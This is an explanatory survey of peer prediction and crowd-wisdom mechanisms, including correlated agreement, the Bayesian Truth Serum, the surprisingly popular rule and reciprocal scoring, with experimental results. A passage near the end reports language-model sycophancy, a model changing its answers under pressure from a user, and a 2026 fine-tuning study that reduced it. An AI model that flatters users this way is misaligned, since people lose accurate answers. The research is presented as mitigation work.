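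The organiser must also know the probabilities, and the graders must accept them. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of the field, Lehmann (2024) notes that most such mechanisms similarly assume that people start with the same beliefs and each observe a noisy signal of the truth. Honesty cannot be a strict equilibrium without some assumption of this type. A teacher could estimate the probabilities from earlier assignments, but would have little data for a new one.

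### "Trick or Treat"

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled online experiment on how people choose among these equilibria. They recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them a story that made the probabilities known to everyone. In the story, a group of children visits a house on Halloween. The house gives out M&M's and gummy bears, and is equally likely to be type A, with 20% M&M's, or type B, with 70%. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks each child which candy they got, and pays them based on their answer and the other children's answers.

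The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' past claims. They received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. 1,988 people played 861 games, and the researchers analysed the 824 games that nobody dropped out of.

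The first payment rule gave $1.50 for matching another player on M&M's and $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, with $0.30 or $0.10 for a mismatch. The second gave $1.50 for either match and $0.10 otherwise. The third and fourth compared each player with all three others, so that unanimous claims were either unstable or badly paid. Players under the fifth rule received a flat $0.90 and played alone.

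| Rule | Players per game | Games analysed | Expected reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same | Outcome by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 103 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games all M&M's, about 5% honest |
| 2 | 3 | 104 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games all gummy bears, under 4% honest |
| 3 | 4 | 103 | $0.90 | $0.80 (unstable) | Under 5% of games in a three-to-one split, none honest |
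| 4 | 4 | 103 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of games all M&M's, none honest |
| Flat pay | 1 | 411 | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two thirds of players honest in every round |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues had hoped that equal payments under the second rule would make it hard for players to coordinate, but 55% of the candies were gummy bears, and players used that imbalance to settle on a common claim, as several said in the exit survey. The third and fourth rules largely prevented uninformative equilibria but did not produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand.

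Flat pay did best, but players on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Honest reporting took almost no effort, since a player only had to name the candy on the screen. A student with 30 essays to read, however, could collect flat pay without opening any of them. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful where honest work takes much more effort than strategic behaviour, but their game couldn't test this.

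Other results are more favourable. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment by Radanovic and colleagues in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students earned extra credit for marking quizzes. Students rewarded under a version of the peer truth serum, which gives more credit for matching on rare answers, marked more accurately than those under simpler schemes. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform. These cases show that rewarding agreement can work in practice, but "Trick or Treat" tests more directly what happens when players know the rule and can learn from each other's reports.

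### Subtracting the matches that mean nothing

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair that makes constant praise worthless. Shnayder and colleagues later extended it beyond two possible marks as correlated agreement, the method that also served to rank forecasters. In peer grading, the chance rate it subtracts comes from the two graders' marks on different essays. If each grader's marks on essays the other hasn't seen are "good" with frequencies f and g, the payment for a shared essay is

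(1 if they match, otherwise 0) − [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

Honest graders match on 68% of shared essays and would match on 50% of pairs of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. Graders who always say "good" match on every shared essay and on every pair of unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Graders who mark at random also earn 0 on average.

The subtraction also helps with drifting standards. Frongillo and colleagues find that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always passing or always failing is no longer a stable outcome, at least under some conditions on what graders observe. But in many cases only one pass mark is stable, and it depends on how graders' impressions are distributed, not on what the teacher wants. They propose asking graders for three grades, such as low, medium and high, which the organiser then converts into pass or fail.

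But graders can coordinate on anything they both see. Suppose half of the essays are long, and both graders say "good" for long essays and "bad" for short ones. They match on every shared essay and on half of the unrelated pairs, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times the honest payment, without reading an essay. If length has nothing to do with quality, an honest grader whose peers all mark by length earns 0.

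If a feature divides the essays evenly and each grader perceives it correctly with probability a, reporting it earns (2a − 1)²/2. Reporting quality, which graders perceive correctly 80% of the time, earns 0.18, while reporting length, which they always perceive correctly, earns 0.5. The payment depends on how reliably graders perceive the same feature, not on whether the organiser cares about it.

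Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem isn't specific to correlated agreement. It affects any mechanism that uses only the graders' reports, with no information about how their observations are distributed. If such a mechanism can elicit two features of an essay, it pays at least as much for one as for the other. The reports don't show which feature the organiser wants, so the better-paid feature could be length and the other quality. Graders would then do at least as well by reporting length, and strictly better if reading takes any effort. There are therefore always settings in which honest reports of quality aren't the best-paid outcome.

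Miller and colleagues recognized part of this problem. An economist on a review panel may have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think, and may slant a report accordingly. Miller and colleagues recommend asking separately about every dimension that would help predict the next report. This is possible for a restaurant's food, decor and service, but harder for everything a grader can notice about an essay.

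### Occasional checks by a trusted grader

If an organiser can have teaching assistants mark a few essays, those marks can be used to check the students' reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that it can be better to rely on these checks alone than to also use peer prediction for the remaining essays. Their scheme compares a student's mark with the trusted mark when there is one and pays a fixed amount otherwise.

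Suppose the assistant is always right and the bonus on a checked essay is the rate of matching the assistant minus the rate of matching across unrelated essays. A careful grader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on a checked essay, and a grader who goes by length earns 0. Suppose also that the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.03 of the bonus. If the organiser checks each mark with probability p and pays a fixed amount for the rest, reading is worthwhile when 0.30p is at least 0.03, so p must be at least 10%, whatever the other students do.

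Now let correlated agreement set the pay for unchecked essays. Honest graders earn 0.18 on those and graders who coordinate on length earn 0.5. For honesty to pay everyone at least as well as length, the organiser needs

0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 ≥ 0.50(1 − p),

which requires checking about 56% of marks. The peer payments make things worse because the checks must outweigh the reward for coordinating on length. Shrinking the peer payments brings the required rate down toward 10%, but never below it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove the corresponding result for all the mechanisms of this type that they knew of, under some conditions on the payments and on the cheap feature.

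The comparison assumes that honesty must be the best-paid outcome. If the organiser accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several, correlated agreement needs no checks, because an honest grader with honest partners earns 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15, while a lone grader who switches to length earns 0. Students may still settle on a different equilibrium. The first two rules in "Trick or Treat" suggest that many groups find a better-paid one even without talking, and students in the same course can talk.

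Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also treat the rewards as free, which is reasonable for course credit but not for money. They report that a grading system with this kind of spot check worked well over three years of a large class. They also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and peer comparison extends the incentive to the layers below, as long as every student knows which layer they are in.

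### Paying for information beyond the obvious

*Mutual information* measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each person the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Processing a signal, whether by lying, rounding or ignoring it, can't increase the information it carries about someone else's report. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains that this can make honesty the best strategy whatever the other person does. Kong and Schoenebeck also show that the original mechanism, after a small adjustment, pays a version of mutual information when everyone is honest.

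Organisers don't know the true joint distribution of the reports, so they have to pay people an estimate that equals the mutual information on average. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies when and how organisers can construct such payments.

Mutual information alone doesn't solve the problem of length. In the running example, the mutual information, using natural logarithms, is 0.066 between two honest graders' quality marks and 0.693 between two reports of length. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) address this problem in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, using their own essay example. Graders perceive length perfectly, writing style correctly 90% of the time and quality correctly 70% of the time, and good essays are usually well written. A grader who reports all three features earns 0.9305, while one who looks only at length and writing earns 0.9190, about 99% as much.

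Their answer is to pay separately for each layer of information. The quality payment depends only on how much a report improves the prediction of another grader's quality judgment once length and writing are known. Graders who have judged quality then earn 0.0115 for that layer and those who have judged only writing earn 0.0041, so careful reading earns 2.8 times as much. These amounts are so small that the organiser has to scale them up heavily. In the example, where reading for quality takes even the quickest graders 5 units of effort, the cheapest scheme that gets them to do it multiplies the quality payment by about 424 and the writing payment by about 0.56. Any error in estimating the quality layer would also be multiplied by about 424.

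A simpler version applies correlated agreement only among essays with the same easily checked features, such as length. When the organiser compares long essays only with long essays, graders who mark by length always match, whether on the same essay or on different ones, so they earn 0. Honest graders still earn 0.18 because quality is unrelated to length in the example.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the organiser now has extra knowledge. Someone must know which features take little effort to judge, or collect enough marks to work it out. Kong and Schoenebeck also assume that careful graders know what a less careful one would say, and that at least two graders find the deepest reading worthwhile. Graders could still coordinate on a feature that nobody listed, such as the name at the top of the page. Spot checks work without such a list but take up a teaching assistant's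 time.

### Graders who submit a chatbot's answer

A language model gives graders another signal they can share with little effort, and it may be more accurate than they are. Suppose a chatbot judges 85% of essays correctly, calls half of them good and gives every student who asks about an essay the same mark. Under correlated agreement, two students who submit its marks earn 0.5 each. If one student instead reads the essays independently, with 80% accuracy, while the others copy, that student matches them on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of essays and earns only 0.21, despite the extra effort of reading.

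Spot checks don't discourage this kind of copying. On checked essays, copiers earn 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 and careful readers earn 0.30. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's argument requires reading to earn more than copying when a check is certain, after subtracting the effort of reading, but here it earns less. The organiser gets fairly accurate marks but could have obtained them from the chatbot directly, and every copier repeats the chatbot's mistakes. The organiser also loses the independent human judgments they might have wanted to combine with the chatbot's.

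Kong and Schoenebeck's approach is more promising here because the organiser can ask the chatbot too. If the organiser compares graders only across essays to which the chatbot gave the same mark, copiers earn 0. Two independent readers match on 68% of shared essays and about 59% of unrelated ones, so each earns about 0.09. This calculation assumes that readers' errors are unrelated to the chatbot's and that the organiser can reproduce the marks the chatbot gave students. Students who all use a different model, or the same model with a different prompt, would still share some information that the organiser's copy doesn't account for.

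### Whether the payments measure quality

A payment rule can reward honesty on average and still be a poor guide to who grades well. Burrell and Schoenebeck call how reliably the payments reflect the quality of people's reports *measurement integrity*. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B. Reliability matters even more if an organiser uses the payments as weights, because weights based mostly on luck give influence to the wrong people.

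If a student's partners judge 80% of essays correctly, correlated agreement pays the student an average of 0.18 per essay for being right 80% of the time and 0.12 for being right 70% of the time. After five essays, the better student has earned more only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. After 50 essays, roughly a whole course of peer grading, this rises to about 74%. These figures assume that everyone is honest and that the organiser knows the correct amount to subtract.

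In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX, and examined how much scores varied and how strong the incentive was to make an effort. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, their analysis also shows that peer grading is likely to violate some of the field's standard assumptions, especially when graders can choose among many possible marks.

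Burrell and Schoenebeck tested mechanisms with simulated students and with real peer grades from four semesters. Most of the standard mechanisms measured grading quality poorly compared with simple baselines. Those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, and a mechanism's theoretical guarantees did not reliably predict how well it resisted such reporting in the experiments. Adding a statistical model of how graders arrive at their marks gave the best compromises between measurement and resistance to strategic reporting, and in some cases improved both.

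## Choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted

The original peer prediction mechanism works only if the organiser knows in advance how readers tend to react to good and bad essays. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, showed that participants can supply this information themselves. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec designed this method, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, to reward honest answers. Researchers later found that the same two questions can also help find the correct answer when most people get it wrong.

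### How the truth serum scores people

Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (an average taken on a logarithmic scale). Someone who gives answer k and predicts the shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first term is the *information score*. It is positive when the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. When α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero.

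The prediction score is a proper scoring rule, so people do best by reporting what they really expect. The information score rewards honest answers because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. People usually think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves, so by their own estimate, the rest of the crowd will tend to underestimate how common it is.

Suppose everyone privately tosses the same coin and reports the result. The coin comes up "yes" either 60% or 90% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely beforehand. If the crowd is large and everyone else is honest, a person can expect the following.

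| Own toss | Chance that it is the 90% coin | Predicted share of "yes" | Expected information score for "yes" | Expected information score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| No | 20% | 66% | −0.12 | 0.17 |

The honest answer has the higher expected score in both rows, even for someone who tossed "no" and expects two thirds of the others to say "yes".

This depends on a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs and draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. In the example, everybody knows both coins and the odds of each. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points to public datasets in which people's starting beliefs are often very different. The crowd must also be large, because in a group of three, a person's own answer makes up a third of the share it is compared with. Later variants work with as few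 as three people, though the first of these handled only questions with two possible answers. Like other peer prediction methods, the truth serum has dishonest equilibria that reward people at least as well as honesty does.

### Overturning a mistaken majority

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turn the idea into a rule that selects the *surprisingly popular* answer. This is the answer whose share of the votes exceeds its average predicted share by the most.

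The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share.

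The two coins show why this works. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. The majority says yes either way, so a majority vote can't distinguish the two cases. Honest predictions fall between 60% and 90% because nobody is certain which case is real. The predictions in the table average about 73% if 60% say yes and about 77% if 90% do. "Yes" is therefore less popular than predicted in the first case and more popular than predicted in the second.

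Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners would give identical votes with identical confidence, even though the correct answer is "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. The reasoners' predictions of how others will vote differ between the two questions, so the surprisingly popular rule gets both right.

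The researchers tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

The improvement varied a lot between subjects. On state capitals, the rule cut errors by 48%, but each of those items named the state's most populous city, which makes mistakes like the Philadelphia one common. On general knowledge it cut errors by only 14%, even though the researchers had picked questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. People seemed to have little idea how others would answer these questions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. To cut errors, the rule therefore needs a majority that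 is wrong and people who can predict how others will answer. An organiser whose questions seldom mislead people should expect a smaller gain than 21.3%.

A majority vote of art professionals is worse at identifying expensive works than the average professional is. Most works are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a piece sensibly guesses that it sold for less than $30,000. Shown a $100,000 work, the average professional has a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the panel does so only 10% of the time, because the vote counts the same background knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule needs only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

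Results on forecasting are weaker. Lee and colleagues tried the approach on American football games in 2018, using people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the corrected results were slightly worse than media experts' forecasts, and a 2020 replication found similar results.

### The rolling circle and the price of a false prediction

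In May 1982, 300,000 students took a version of the SAT, an American college admissions test, that asked how many times circle A turns as it rolls once around the outside of circle B, which has three times its radius. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) printed the question and its five answer options. The intended answer was 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. The correct answer is 4, which wasn't among the options.

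A would turn three times if it rolled along a straight line as long as B's circumference. Going around B adds another turn. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* suggests imagining a coin rolling around a poppy seed. The coin turns once, although the distance around the seed is negligible. A's centre also travels around a circle with four times A's radius, which gives the same total of four turns.

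*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) uses the problem to explain why predictions about others' answers can reveal knowledge. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can easily see why others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4.

Suppose 65 of 100 people say 3 and 35 say 4, and everybody predicts that 80% will say 3 and 20% will say 4. The answer 3 gets 15 percentage points less than predicted and 4 gets 15 more, so 4 is surprisingly popular and is chosen.

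If 19 of the people who answer 3 falsely predict that nobody will give that answer, the average prediction falls to 0.81 × 80% = 64.8%. The actual share is still 65%, so 3 wins by 0.2 percentage points. The 19 people didn't have to change their answers, and they were not penalized for lying, because the selection rule uses the predictions but doesn't score them.

Under the full truth serum, a prediction of 0% would add 0.65 × ln(0 / 0.65), which is minus infinity, to the prediction score. The 19 could predict 1% instead, which brings the average to 64.99% and still makes 3 the winner, but with α = 1 each of their prediction scores would fall from −0.06 to −2.35. Each false prediction also makes 3 look more surprising, which raises the information score of everyone who says 3, but only by about 0.04. Whatever the others do, each of the 19 would gain about 2.2 points by predicting honestly.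 For this reason, Prelec and colleagues recommend adding the truth serum when a topic is controversial enough that people might try to manipulate the result.

The penalty deters only people who care more about their score than about which answer wins. A group that shares its payments can also get around it. The 19 false predictions move about 10.6 points from the people who say 4 to the people who say 3, so the 65 could compensate the liars and still gain. Using the median prediction would help here because it stays at 80%. In the ideal model, the median works as well as the mean for a yes-no question because every honest prediction lies between the two possible shares.

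### A minority that agrees on something false

False answers can be harder to deter than false predictions. Suppose 70 of 100 people give the correct answer and expect only 5% to disagree. The other 30 all give the same wrong answer and correctly predict that 30% will give it. They may have heard the same false rumour, or they may be *Sybil accounts*, which one party controls and presents as separate people. The average prediction for the wrong answer is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%. Its actual share is 30%, which is higher than predicted, so the wrong answer wins.

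Majority voting would have got this right. The full truth serum doesn't help, because with α = 1 it gives each of the 30 about 1.25 points and deducts about 0.54 from each of the 70. The 30 predicted the votes perfectly, and their answer was much more common than the 70 expected.

Prelec's model rules this out by assuming that people's evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, and that everyone knows how common each kind of evidence would be. In the Philadelphia question, unexpected agreement comes from people who know something. But a correlated error that most people don't know about can produce the same votes and predictions. An organiser can't distinguish the two from the reports alone, so before letting a surprisingly popular minority overrule everyone else, they need some outside reason to think that its members reached their answer separately.

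### Asking psychologists about their own research

In a survey published in 2012, Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein used the truth serum to study questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. They asked respondents whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it.

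The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individuals. They told one group that a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by a scoring method published in *Science*. They linked to the article but didn't explain the formula. The donations did depend on the scores. They told the control group only that a donation would be made.

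| Practice | Admitted in control group | Admitted in truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all the outcomes a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
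| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Leaving out falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. The increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, where false denials are most likely. The researchers treat higher rates as more accurate, which seems reasonable because few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed.

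How a survey defines and words a practice may matter much more than the incentive. Fiedler and Schwarz later surveyed German psychologists using different wording and a different definition of prevalence, and put the prevalence of failing to report all outcomes below 10%. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy and found that 47.9% admitted to the practice.

The survey can't show whether the scoring made people more honest, because the truth serum group was both asked to be honest and rewarded for it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* makes the same objection to most tests of the truth serum. Experimenters usually tell people that honesty will earn them the most without explaining the formula, which the review calls the "intimidation method". The method seems to work. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when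 the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the promise that honesty would earn them the most, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But the promise could have this effect with any formula, and people might stop believing it if they worked out how to earn more by lying.

Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the promise. People said which names they recognised, some of which were made up, and saw their score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names as the survey went on. This is some evidence that the scoring itself works, though the review describes it as weak.

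### Pivoting

Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019) applies a similar idea to numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. The simplest version, *minimal pivoting*, takes the average estimate f and moves it away from the average guess g by the difference between the two, giving f + (f − g).

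Suppose people estimate how often a coin lands heads. They have all seen the same ten tosses, three of them heads, and each has also seen ten private tosses. The true rate is 60%. If each person reports the share of heads in all 20 tosses, their average estimate is 45%, because every estimate includes the same unlucky ten. People expect others' private tosses to match their own estimate of the coin, so their predictions of others' estimates average (3 + 4.5) / 20 = 37.5%. Minimal pivoting adds the 7.5-point gap between the two averages to the average estimate, which gives 52.5%. Doubling the adjustment would give 60%, but the organiser would have to know that half of each person's evidence is shared. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction than the minimal one.

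In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments in which minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the simple average. With coins, it helped most when the true rate was near 50% and less when the rate was near 0 or 100%. It did badly on Wang and colleagues' forecasting data. Minimal pivoting also shares a weakness with the surprisingly popular rule, because the formula doesn't penalize people for a false guess about the others.

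### Crowds of language models

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) find that the surprisingly popular rule can make a crowd of language models less accurate. They use the models' answers to many questions to calculate how likely each model is to give a particular answer, given another model's answer, instead of asking the models for predictions. They simulate four models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. With two possible answers, majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

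One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so each one's answer is easy to predict from the other's. The rule therefore discounts their votes as unsurprising and picks the wrong answer. Ai and colleagues propose an "inverse" rule that compares each vote with what the other models would have predicted if they had given a different answer. This rule picks the right answer in the example and was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation.

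Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule does worse because language models have fewer systematic biases than human crowds. But their theory assumes that the models' errors are independent, so it doesn't cover questions like the Philadelphia one, where most of the crowd makes the same mistake for the same reason. On three real datasets, with four models from 2024, the inverse rule beat majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17.2% of the time and the inverse rule 18.7%, so most of the shared errors remained.

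The truth serum can also serve as a training reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. For each question, they sample a group of responses from a single model. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer, and its reward is its truth serum score. After training without an answer key, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

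When Mytsyk and colleagues left out the prediction score, the improvement disappeared. This resembles the rolling-circle case, where people had no reason to be honest because their predictions were not scored. But the peer truth serum, which asks for no predictions, worked about as well as the full method. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers, which both methods offer, causes the improvement.

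In their setup, the honest answer is the one the model believes, which may be wrong. If every response in a group gives the same wrong answer and predicts that the others will too, each one scores zero, the same as if they had all been correct.

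## Scoring forecasters on predicting other people's judgments

In the truth serum, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, while *reciprocal scoring* uses only the prediction. Each forecaster gives a number and earns more the closer that number is to the forecasts of a separate group. A ministry could use it to reward people this month for forecasts about the next ten years.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method partly for questions whose answers can never be observed, such as how many lives a policy would save. Ordinary conditional forecasts work badly for such questions. Suppose an organiser asks how many people will die in an epidemic if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with the requirement, because governments are more likely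 to impose one when an epidemic is severe. Karger and colleagues instead ask for a forecast of deaths as things stand and another of deaths if the policy began immediately with nothing else changed. The difference between the two forecasts is the policy's estimated effect, but nobody can observe both outcomes.

The method has four steps.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into teams that can't communicate with each other.
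2. Members of each team share evidence and argue among themselves.
3. Each forecaster submits a forecast, knowing that the organiser will compare it with the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between the two.

The formula resembles a quadratic proxy score, but here the forecasters know that their task is to predict other people.

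### Ten questions with known answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested how accurate such forecasts are, using ten questions that would resolve on June 30. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, oil and share prices, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers recruited participants online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed the survey or gave illogical answers. For each question, participants gave a median estimate and four other points showing how uncertain they were.

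Everyone received $5, and five people in each group won $100. People in one group won by forecasting closest to the real outcomes, and people in another won by forecasting closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

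| Basis of the prize | People | Error of median estimate | Error across all five points | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Real outcomes (the superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the error of the median estimate, people who predicted superforecasters' judgments did as well as people who predicted outcomes. On the other measure, the first group did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the control group.

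This is good evidence that a prize for predicting experts makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about reciprocal scoring. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out, the participants predicted a separate panel, whereas in reciprocal scoring two groups predict each other. The superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, which anchored their forecasts. The instructions also told participants that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

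Participants seem to have taken this advice. On seven of the ten questions, the people paid to match the superforecasters had a median forecast further from the superforecasters' median than the people paid to match reality did. For deaths in India on June 30, for example, the superforecasters' median was 1,565, compared with 2,464 for the people paid to match them and 2,406 for the people paid to match reality. The two groups apparently treated their tasks as the same, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they expect a panel to be wrong.

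### Thirteen policies without known answers

Karger and colleagues also ran a two-week tournament in the summer of 2020, in which two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's judgments. The teams forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under eleven individual policies and two policy bundles.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Together they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, about 48,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save none. Some of this agreement required no knowledge of epidemics, because a bundle should save at least as many lives as any one of its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people should save at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than fifty.

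The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against reported deaths, were much too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September 2021, the country had already reported almost 317,000. One pandemic is a small sample, and the forecasters may have had good reasons for what they expected in August 2020. Still, the two teams' agreement with each other did not reveal the error.

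Later studies of the policies offer a partial check on the forecasters' rankings. Karger and colleagues found that these studies broadly supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for banning only large gatherings, but gave weak support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Even a perfect match between the rankings and the studies would be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, notes that two teams could each look for the best study of COVID-19 policies, find the same one and report its results.

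### Reporting 60% while believing 30%

Let M be the other team's median. A forecaster who reports r expects a penalty of

(r − E[M])² + Var(M),

where E[M] is the value the forecaster expects M to take. As with proxy scores, the report affects only the first term, so the best report is E[M]. The forecaster's own belief about the event doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who believes the chance is 30% but expects the other team to say 60% should therefore report 60%, and honesty would add 0.09 to their expected penalty.

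If forecasters all expect each other to be biased, their scores can seem to confirm it even when nobody is. Suppose that every member of both teams privately believes 30% but thinks the others believe 60%. They all report 60% and receive perfect scores, and the ministry sees two independent teams in complete agreement. The feedback then reinforces each forecaster's mistaken belief about the others.

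The rule also discourages people from using information that few others have. Suppose everyone starts at 60% and one forecaster finds a document that lowers their estimate to 30%. If the other team has a probability h of finding it too and moving to 30%, the forecaster's best report is (60 − 30h)%, which ranges from 60% if the other team is certain to miss the document to 30% if it is certain to find it.

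Karger and colleagues present a formal model in which honesty is still the best strategy. Each forecaster cares about both accuracy and the prize, and receives a private signal that is right on average. Their best report is a weighted average of their own belief and what they expect others to report. Since the signal is their best guess at both, they report it.

This result depends on an assumption that forecasters begin with no information in common. In practice, most have read the same news. Suppose they all see a public estimate, and an honest forecaster would give their private signal a share w of the weight and the public estimate the rest. If the prize makes up a share s of their motivation, then in equilibrium the private signal gets a weight of

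w(1 − s) / (1 − ws).

With w at one half, forecasters give their private signal a third of the weight when the prize is half of their motivation, and 9% when the prize is nine tenths of it. If they care only about the prize, they all repeat the public estimate. Waggoner and Chen found the same limit for graders paid to match each other.

### Relying on skilled forecasters

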